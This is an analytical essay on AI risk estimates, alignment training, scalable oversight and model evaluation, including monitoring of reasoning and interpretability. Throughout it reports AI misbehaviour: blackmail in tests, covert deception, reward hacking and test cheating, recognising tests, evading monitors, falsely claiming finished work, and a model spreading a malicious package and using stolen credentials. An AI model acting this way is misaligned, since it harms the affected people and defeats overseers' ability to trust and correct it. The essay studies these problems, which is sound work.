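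Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar diagnosis by using language models to break down the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly over what would happen and what would cause it, and seldom over values. For instance, LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do, but they disagree about how quickly abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast's guests are not a representative sample of experts, but the result suggests that evidence could in principle reduce the disagreement.

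Differences in knowledge explain some of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety research. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher estimates. Studying the risks may have raised their estimates, but people who are already worried are also more likely to study them. Carlsmith likewise admits that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already concerned.

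### Whether the probabilities mean anything

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics and a count of asteroids. Human extinction by AI has no past cases and no comparable theory, so forecasters have only their own judgement. Stating that judgement as a percentage makes it look more exact than it is.

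They also doubt that success at ordinary forecasting carries over to rare dangers. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to an event whose true chance is 0.01%, the mistake adds only about 0.0001 to the expected penalty. Calling a 60% event 70% likely adds 0.01, a hundred times as much. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still exaggerate every rare danger a hundredfold. Large underestimates might also go unnoticed.

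Evidence from a 2022 forecasting tournament partly supports them. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked the tournament's short-term predictions and found little relation between forecasters' accuracy on them and their beliefs about long-term risk. Both groups had also underestimated progress in AI, so the superforecasters' low figures deserve no special trust either.

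Carlsmith replies that people's actions "will often express 'bets'" about the future even if they never make a forecast. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would halve the risk of losing 1,000. It is worth buying if the risk exceeds 0.2%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 0.2%.

This reply is sound but limited. A government that takes the precaution only has to believe that the risk is above 0.2%, and a rough estimate may be enough for that. But the threshold also depends on how large people think the loss would be. If they treat extinction as infinitely bad, any risk above zero would justify any measure, including ones that cause disasters of their own.

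Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that are useful across a wide range of risk levels, such as stronger computer security and better ways to detect failures. That is sensible for cheap measures with other benefits, but it doesn't settle what to do about expensive measures that make sense only if the risk is large. A government needs at least a rough idea of how large the risk is to reject those measures, just as it does to adopt them.

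### Chappell's minimal argument

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) tries to justify action without a precise estimate of the risk. He starts from the claim that people will build superintelligence sooner or later, since nothing in principle prevents it. He thinks any reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that this happens within five years. He argues that the stakes are very high and nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it, and that even slower progress would carry a credible risk of gradual disempowerment. He concludes that the danger warrants urgent investigation and precautions.

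The 1% in this argument is the chance that the technology arrives. If the chance of extinction after its arrival were 10%, the overall chance of extinction from it would be 0.1%. That is equivalent to about 8 million expected deaths, which is still large by the standards of public safety. But Chappell doesn't derive the 10% or any other figure. He relies on the premise that people should not neglect a technology they can't be confident of surviving.

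A commenter called fergusq objected that even 1% is too high, arguing that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive in any given decade and that current language models lack essential abilities, such as noticing what they cannot do and efficiently learning to do it. Chappell answered that superintelligence is much more likely in a decade of extraordinary progress, when experts take the possibility seriously, than in a decade picked at random. The acceleration that METR measured later in 2026 strengthens his answer.

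Another commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, objected that nobody could refute such a claim. If ten years pass without superintelligence, someone who gave it a 2% chance and someone who gave it 0.002% can both say they were right. This is true of any single forecast of an unlikely event, and it's a good reason not to care much about the difference between 1% and 2%. It's a weaker reason to ignore the risk, since a family whose house has never burned down can't refute its insurer's estimate of the fire risk either.

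fergusq also argued that further work would do little good even if the risk were real. AI companies and governments already take it seriously, and researchers cannot study the safety of a technology that does not yet exist. The second claim is too strong, because researchers have already studied reward hacking and resistance to shutdown in existing models. But the objection identifies something that Chappell's argument omits. A danger can be serious while a particular remedy for it is useless.

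### Jones's economic models

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much risk a society should accept to become richer. In one case from *The AI Dilemma* (2024), AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year that people use it. They choose when to stop using it, and from then on the risk ends and their consumption stays constant.

Using AI for another year adds 10% to consumption in every later year, but it also brings a 1% chance of losing all those years. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The gain is then worth 0.10 and the expected loss is 0.01 × *v*. Estimates of how much Americans pay to avoid fatal risks put *v* at about six. The expected loss is therefore 0.06 at first, which is less than the gain, so it makes sense to continue.

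As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. They should stop when *v* reaches ten, because the loss then equals the gain. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, then *v* = 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today. In that case, *v* reaches ten when *c* is about 55, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is 33%.

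If the benefit of extra consumption shrinks faster, so that wellbeing is a constant minus 1/*c*, then *v* = 7*c* − 1. People should stop once consumption has risen by 57%, after about four and a half years and a total risk of about 4%. With an annual risk of 2% instead of 1%, the initial loss would be 0.12, and neither society should start. A government therefore cannot use the model to decide what to do unless it knows the risk quite precisely, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody does. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI would greatly extend their lives.

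In a 2025 paper, Jones asks how much to spend on making AI safer. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Removing a 1% chance of death is therefore worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US income per head. If the danger is spread over 20 years, that would justify spending $5,000 per person each year, or nearly 6% of national income. Jones counts only people alive today, and including future generations would raise the figure. He compares this with the first year of Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its income to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

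But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. If the money removed only a tenth of the risk, the justified amount would fall to about 0.6% of income a year.

### Why a case for precaution does not pick a response

The expected net benefit of a response is *p* × *r* × *L* − *C*, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *r* is the share of that risk the response would remove, *L* is the loss and *C* is the cost. When two responses cost the same, the one with the higher *r* is better whether *p* is 1% or 50%. A higher *p* can make an expensive response worthwhile, but it isn't evidence that the response would work.

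Suppose that a research programme would remove a fifth of the risk. A moratorium might remove three quarters of it if every country complied, but might increase it by a tenth if careful developers stopped and reckless ones continued. With a 20% chance of full compliance, the moratorium would remove 7% of the risk on average, which is less than research would. With a 50% chance, it would remove about 33%, which is more. These figures are invented, and even someone certain that AI is dangerous would need to know the real ones to choose between research and a moratorium.

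Carlsmith's stages illustrate the same problem. A moratorium aims to lower the chance that people can build the systems, and alignment research aims to lower the chance that safe ones are much harder to build. Halving either chance would halve his total, but his calculation doesn't show which is easier to halve. Chappell likewise says that the form of the response needs further discussion.

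## Training models to behave as intended and supervising their work

The amount of risk that alignment research could remove depends on whether developers can train models to behave as intended and whether people can judge models' work that is too difficult for them to do themselves. Training has made many kinds of misbehaviour much rarer in tests. Methods for supervising superhuman work are less advanced, and researchers have had to test them on work that someone can still check.

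### Learning from human comparisons

A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. Developers usually begin by training it on good answers that people wrote, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method derives a score from people's choices between answers, because people can often tell which of two answers is better even though nobody can write a formula for a good one.

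The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the best. After collecting many thousands of such choices, developers train another network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts what people will choose. If it scores answer A at *r*A and answer B at *r*B, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. The reward model's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the person's choice, the same measure that developers use for text prediction.

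Developers then train the original model by reinforcement learning, with the reward model standing in for the person. For each answer, the model earns

*r* − β × log(*p*new / *p*old),

where *r* is the answer's score, and *p*new and *p*old are the probabilities that the model gives that answer now and gave it before this stage. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the original model, and β sets its size. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those that people compared. Without it, training tends to find strange answers that score highly and that nobody wants, which is a form of reward hacking.

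Suppose the original model gives a rude answer 90% of the time and a polite one 10% of the time, and the polite answer scores one point higher. Optimal training multiplies the odds of a polite answer by e^(1/β), which raises its probability from 10% to 23% if β is 1 and to 94% if β is 0.2. A smaller β makes the model follow the reward model more closely, including its mistakes.

Some of those mistakes come from the raters. They tend to like answers that agree with them, so training can teach a model to flatter.

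### Written principles and the reasons for them

Comparisons are also expensive, and they don't record why a person preferred one answer. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, which replaces many comparisons with written principles. The model answers a request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. They then have an AI model choose the answer in each pair that better fits the principles, and use its choices to train the reward model. Anyone can read and debate the principles, but how the model applies them still depends on its training.

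*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes later attempts to stop the blackmail that Anthropic's 2025 experiments had revealed. Training on situations very similar to the test made blackmail much rarer but did not improve the model's results on a separate set of alignment tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on imitation tests of this kind, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants it to have, and on fictional stories about AI systems behaving admirably had broader effects, although these texts looked nothing like the tests. Together they cut misbehaviour of the blackmail type by more than two thirds. Anthropic also found that teaching Claude to explain the reasons for good behaviour worked better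 than only showing it examples.

OpenAI trains models to reason about their rules before acting, a method it calls deliberative alignment. A model is first given the relevant rules and answers requests. Developers keep the responses that apply the rules well and train the model on them without showing it the rules, so that it learns to recall the rules unprompted. They then train it further with reinforcement learning, in which a grader with access to the rules scores its answers.

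### How much misbehaviour remains

In a study published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, used deliberative alignment to reduce covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. The training rules prohibited covert action and strategic deception, and required the model to share its reasoning and to refuse a task and alert someone if it could not comply. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that, across 26 tests that differed from the training tasks and came from different researchers, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for the model o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

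The improvement was much smaller in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, where deception, such as falsely claiming to have fixed a piece of code, fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured the two results differently and does not fully understand why the second was weaker. One possible reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The training increased this awareness, and covert actions became more common when researchers removed it from a model's written reasoning. Some of the thirtyfold reduction may therefore reflect better recognition of tests.

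More recent figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Behaviour in tests without the usual safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around a warning or a denial of access | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a flag planted outside its assigned target during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Follows improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
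| Causes a misaligned outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI wrote the test of warnings after Astra's training had ended. It devised the planted flags after the Hugging Face incident and did not build training tasks to imitate them. The improvement is therefore better evidence than a high score on familiar problems. But the two models differ in data, training and ability, so the figures don't show which method worked. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

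A score of zero does not prove that a behaviour has gone. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (with 95% confidence). At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 3,000 failures. Real tasks also differ from the trials. OpenAI makes the same point about its planted flags, which tested only two pieces of infrastructure during one kind of exercise.

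Anthropic's models have misbehaved in ways that its tests did not predict. In one of four incidents that Anthropic has examined, Claude Mythos 5 was doing a hacking exercise that a configuration error had connected to the real internet. It uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this serious.

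In a simulation based on the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced the biased reasoning models used to justify such actions. Training clearly changes behaviour, and some of the change extends to unfamiliar situations. The evidence from both companies shows that misbehaviour has become rarer, but it does not show that training has removed its causes.

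### When the work exceeds the supervisor

All these methods need someone or something to tell good work from bad. A person can judge a summary of a short article, but may miss a flaw in a new proof or in 10,000 lines of code. Training then rewards work that looks right. Suppose a model makes obvious errors in 10% of its answers and subtle errors in another 10%. If raters catch only the obvious errors, training can remove those and leave the subtle ones. The model then makes half as many errors, but it appears perfect to the raters because they catch none of those that remain.

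Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI work that people cannot fully check themselves. One method is to have an AI model criticise the work, so that a person only has to check whether each criticism is correct. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that such critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but that the critic sometimes invents problems. The critic may also miss flaws, especially if it had the same training as the model that produced the work.

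In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. Suppose an answer depends on a calculation with a million steps, far too many for the judge to check. One debater states the result at the halfway point, and the other says which half contains an error. They then divide that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds the dispute is narrowed to a single step that the judge can check. *The Oversight Game* (2025) gives the general theoretical result that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

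The result holds only if the honest debater can find the faulty half. A dishonest debater could build an argument so tangled that neither side knows where it fails. Researchers have since designed a version of debate that remains reliable in such cases under certain conditions, but scientific and political judgements rarely break down into steps as neatly as calculations do.

Experiments support a more modest claim, that debate can help judges reach the right answer. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, models that had read a story debated questions about it before judges who had not read it. Human judges were right 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several experiments in which judges also did better with two opposing debaters than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong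 answer half the time. Many of the human errors with a single adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. However, the judges in Khan and colleagues' study lacked information that the debaters had, while a person supervising a superintelligence would also lack its ability.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate helped human judges more than it helped weaker AI models, whose results were mixed. This matters because developers would like to use AI judges to save human time. But some of the judges were nearly as capable as the debaters, so debate may have had little to add. The debaters also argued for assigned statements, so the experiment did not test how judges would cope with the most misleading claim a debater could find.

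In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), models worked through their disagreements together instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% but worsened those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. Apparently, weak judges found an agreed account easier to check, while stronger ones learned from the conflict. These figures come from one pair of models, and a second pair showed no significant difference between judges.

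How well oversight works also depends on how far the system is ahead of its overseer. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues measured this in four games using Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. They calculated results for an overseer rated 400 points below the system, a gap at which the weaker player in chess would expect to score about 9%. The overseer would succeed about 52% of the time in debate but only 9 to 14% of the time in the other games, which included finding a hidden flaw in code. Success rates fell further as the system got stronger.

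Another approach is to assume that the supervisor will make mistakes and rely on the stronger model to answer correctly despite them. In 2023 OpenAI researchers led by Collin Burns trained GPT-4 on answers from a far weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. They measured how much of the gap between the two models' abilities the training recovered. For example, the weak model might score 60% and the strong model 90% when trained on correct answers. If the strong model scores 75% when trained on the weak model's answers, it has recovered half the gap. With the best method, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

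The student model can outperform its teacher because it already has much of the relevant knowledge, and imperfect answers may be enough to show it which task to do. But a very capable student might instead learn to predict its teacher's mistakes, since that would earn a better score. If the student were superhuman, nobody would have the correct answers needed to tell which it had learned.

### AI systems that do alignment research

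If AI speeds up the development of more capable models, alignment research done at human speed may fall behind. Developers have therefore begun to automate it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces faults such as flattery and political bias with little human help. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers in a study on training strong models with weak supervision.

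Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the largest test so far, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten faults that public tests already measure, including deception, reward hacking and giving away private information. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, invented training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each trial took about half an hour on one chip. The agents could see one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

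The agents could not see the test questions, copy the behaviour of a stronger model or use a method that significantly reduced the small model's general ability. Their best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, according to Anthropic. The methods also improved results on tests that the agents had not optimised for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Optimising for only one test produced no improvement that carried over, so the agents' success depended on people choosing a varied set of tests.

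Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas and received 30, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours of searching on average. This does not show that the agents are better researchers, because the people had up to eight hours to write a proposal but could not test it and try again, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The highest of many scores is also likely to be inflated by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high.

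Anthropic's headline comparison also exaggerates the difference. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals closed 20% on average across six researchers. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues themselves draw a fairer conclusion, that agents can cheaply find promising methods for people to refine. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

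A monitor also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance, but in some they disguised a prohibited plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from detected cheating.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released, using only about 2,400 training examples. The score covers only the ten faults, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

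### Whether AI systems can vouch for their successors

The more ambitious plan is for each generation of AI systems to align the next and provide the evidence that it is safe. This is circular if people trust each system because its predecessor approved it. If each approval had a 2% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous system, the chance of at least one such mistake in 20 generations would be 33%.

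Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the plan to automate alignment research could fail even if no system tried to sabotage it. Researchers can check whether a program runs, but they have no clear test of whether an experiment on a weak model reveals how a much stronger one will behave. Human judgement on such questions is often wrong, and agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Current models already misreport difficult work. The paper cites developers' own figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples.

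Sound studies can also add up to a false conclusion. Suppose ten studies all find a new model safe, and each had a 20% chance of missing a danger. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about one in ten million. But if they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and would all miss the danger if it were wrong, the chance is at least 5%. Studies by copies of one model are likely to share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues think that debate and similar methods don't yet solve this problem, because they break a question into parts without a good way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

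Defenders of the plan reply that people need not trust the whole chain at once. The first system can be weak enough for people to check thoroughly, and each successor can be only slightly more capable, so that its predecessor can still understand it. People can also choose the tests, keep some hidden and accept only results that pass them, as Chen and colleagues did. Others can verify a proof or a training method even if the researcher who produced it is untrustworthy.

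This reply is convincing for faults that people already know how to measure. It does not cover dangers that nobody can test for, or the overall decision that a superhuman system is safe to use. In most sciences, later failures expose such mistakes, but releasing a misaligned superintelligence might leave no chance to correct the error. The best argument for automating alignment research is that refusing to do so may be worse. If companies automate the rest of AI research anyway, a small number of people would be left to check systems that improve ever faster.

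### Whether alignment research speeds up capabilities

Some critics think alignment research has increased the danger by making models more useful. Training models with human feedback is their main example. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers, trained this way, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Later that year the company used the same method to make ChatGPT, whose success drew money and competitors into the field.

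Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, argued in 2023 that the method had little effect on the pace of AI. He said that developers had other ways to make models useful, such as training them on examples of good answers, and would soon have found better ones. He also thought that researchers had to get simple methods working before they could study the harder problem of supervising work that people cannot judge. Nobody can observe what would have happened without human feedback, so its net effect remains uncertain.

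Research that speeds up AI can still be worthwhile if it speeds up safety work more. Suppose that superhuman systems are eight years away and making them safe would take ten. A discovery that brings the systems forward by one year and shortens the safety work to seven years would close the two-year gap. If it shortened the safety work by only six months, the gap would grow to two and a half years.

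In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether common measures of safety are distinct from measures of capability. They combined models' results on a dozen general tests into a single capability score, then compared how the models ranked on that score and on each safety test. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings. Two tests of how well chat models satisfy human preferences had correlations of 79% and 62%. Different capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the preference tests were hardly distinct from them. A company could raise its score on a preference test by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety.

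Scores on two sets of questions that researchers use in experiments on scalable oversight had correlations of 78% and 89% with general ability. A good experiment on debate measures how much the debate helps a weak judge, not how many questions the strong model can answer, so Ren and colleagues go too far when they conclude that much of this work amounts to improving general ability. They also describe a better argument against scalable oversight, which is that once human judgement is too weak to train models further, developers need better supervision to keep making them more capable.

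Not all safety scores rise with ability. In the same data, more capable models were more likely to flatter users, with a correlation of −67% between ability and resistance to flattery. Chen and colleagues' later results show that training can reduce such faults while leaving a model's general ability roughly the same. Their agents could presumably search for ways to increase ability too, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly because feedback on ability is easier to obtain. The objection is weakest against work on faults that get worse as models improve, since ordinary capability research is unlikely to fix them by accident.

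## Checking what a model has learned before relying on it

Training can make a model misbehave less often without giving it the goals its developers intended, so developers need ways to tell whether it has those goals. They can test how the model behaves, read the reasoning it writes down, examine the calculations inside it, or let outsiders investigate it. All four methods have uncovered real faults, but none can yet show that a highly capable model has no serious ones.

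### What a passed test is worth

A behavioural test gives a model an opportunity to misbehave and records what it does. Testers do not need a theory of how the network produces the behaviour. But they learn only how the model acts in situations they thought of, where it may detect that it is being tested.

Suppose that 20% of models are misaligned, and that a test catches 80% of those but also fails 5% of the aligned ones. Of 1,000 models, 200 are misaligned and 40 of them pass. The other 800 are aligned and 760 of them pass. In total 800 models pass, so a model that passes has a 5% chance of being misaligned. Now suppose that many misaligned models recognise the test and behave well during it, so that it catches only 30% of them. Then 140 misaligned models pass along with the 760 aligned ones, and the chance is about 16%, not much lower than the 20% before testing.

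A second test helps only if it can catch misaligned models that the first one missed. If each test catches 80% of misaligned models and their errors are independent, a model that passes both has about a 1% chance of being misaligned. If the same misaligned models recognise both tests and pass them, the chance stays at about 5%, as it was after the first test.

Models recognize tests often enough that the lower detection rate matters in practice. This evaluation awareness may have exaggerated the improvement in the 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research. In early 2026, Apollo examined a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

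The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, but it is hard to know when this has worked. Scale's *I’m Afraid I Can’t Let You Do That* describes an attempt to repeat Anthropic's blackmail test on Claude Opus 4. The model recognized the first version, set at a company called TechCorp, as a test. After the testers added ordinary office emails and made the incriminating ones subtler, its reasoning no longer mentioned a test. The model may have believed the new scenario was real, or it may still have suspected a test without writing that down.

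### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Tests can change a company's plans. In August 2026, after internal tests, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI began releasing the model in September with stronger safeguards.

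The successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised.

A failed test is often better evidence than a passed one. In the example above, a model that fails has an 80% probability of being misaligned, and that probability is still 60% when the test catches only 30% of misaligned models. A failure can also mislead, since a model may break rules because it believes nothing in the test is real. But Claude Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation when it attacked real computers, so developers cannot dismiss a failure because the model thought the test wasn't real.

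OpenAI made this decision under heavy scrutiny over the Hugging Face incident, and it might act differently when the evidence is weaker or a rival is further ahead. Withholding a model from customers also does not reduce the risks of using it inside the company, where the Hugging Face attack began. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI has introduced an alignment evaluation that can also block internal use.

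### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text, called a chain of thought, can reveal a plan before the model carries it out, and a second model can search it for signs of misconduct far faster than a person could. A model usually needs this text to solve hard problems, because the network can do only a limited amount of calculation before each word, and writing lets it build on earlier results. Monitoring reveals least about easy steps, which the model can work out without writing anything.

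A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. Developers can make the record worse by training on it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for writing about cheating eventually produced one that still cheated but no longer mentioned it. According to Gizmodo, a paper from the same year, co-authored by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among others, described monitoring this reasoning as valuable but "fragile".

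GPT-6 Astra bore out the warning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning. Astra also has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its reasoning. Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they do not show that it would try unprompted. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text, and thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

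Less readable reasoning makes other results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The same difference would appear if Astra behaved no better than Sol but the monitor detected only half as much of its misbehaviour. Astra also did much better on tests that score actions directly, such as the planted flags, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

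Commercial pressure could make the problem worse. Astra uses a design called a looped transformer, which passes text through the same parts of the network repeatedly and so can do more calculation before writing each word. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. Without such a standard, a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable could lose customers to a competitor with a more efficient design.

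### Looking inside the network

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, might reveal what a model does not write down. Those computations are hard to understand because they consist of huge quantities of unlabelled numbers. In July 2026 Anthropic described a way to translate a small part of them into words. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, the researchers identified the pattern of internal activity that makes Claude more likely to say that word later. They can then list the words whose patterns are active at any moment, including words that Claude never writes.

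Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) takes its title from a theory in neuroscience, in which many specialised parts of the brain share information through one small channel. Researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. It answered 8, and the pattern for "spider" was active as it worked out the answer, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6, so the pattern was part of the calculation. In another experiment, they removed the most active patterns. Claude still wrote fluently, but it lost almost all its ability to reason in several steps.

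The researchers then returned to the blackmail scenario, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves well. The patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before the model had written anything. When the researchers switched off these and similar patterns, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour apparently depended partly on recognising the test, though switching off the patterns may have disturbed its reasoning in other ways.

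The method also exposed misconduct. During checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system but falsified a performance score instead, and "manipulation" was active as it typed the invented values. In a model that Anthropic had trained to sabotage code, "secretly" and "fraud" were active even when its answers looked ordinary. Planting a fault like this lets researchers test a method against a known answer, but planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones.

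Anthropic calls the method imperfect. It detects only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment, and the patterns it reads make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. The model could therefore have a harmful plan even if the list contains no alarming words. An alarming word also doesn't prove bad intentions, since "fraud" would presumably appear if the model were helping an accountant detect it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently reproduced some of the findings on another model.

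Anthropic has also used the discovery in training. It taught a model what to say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its decisions. The model became less dishonest, and "honest" and "integrity" became active during the tests. This may be a useful way to improve behaviour, but if developers train a model to have reassuring internal patterns, those patterns may no longer be independent evidence, as can happen with written reasoning.

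### Safety cases

Developers have begun to combine these kinds of evidence in safety cases. A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. British law has required operators of offshore oil platforms to prepare safety cases since the 1990s.

Apollo's planned work at OpenAI shows what such an argument might contain. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the four claims that Apollo will assess: training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, demanding tests do not bring out subversion, models have not attempted it in internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If the last claim is false, the evidence for the second and third is much weaker, because subversion could have gone unnoticed. Astra's less readable reasoning therefore makes the last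 three claims harder to support.

A safety case can also understate the risk by treating two checks as independent when the same models can evade both. Suppose 5% of the models that pass a test are misaligned, and a monitor misses 10% of misaligned models' harmful actions. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.5% chance that a model that passed is misaligned and gets a given harmful action past the monitor. But the misaligned models that pass may be the ones that are good at recognising when someone is checking, and the monitor may miss more of their harmful actions. If it misses nearly all of them, the chance is close to 5%.

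Authors who already believe the conclusion may not look hard for such errors. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case was full of mistakes, and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. AI companies also face the temptation to assume that their systems are safe. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

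### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside reviewers have less reason to assume that a model is safe, but they need enough access to check. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. All three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth team could only send the model questions, and it failed.

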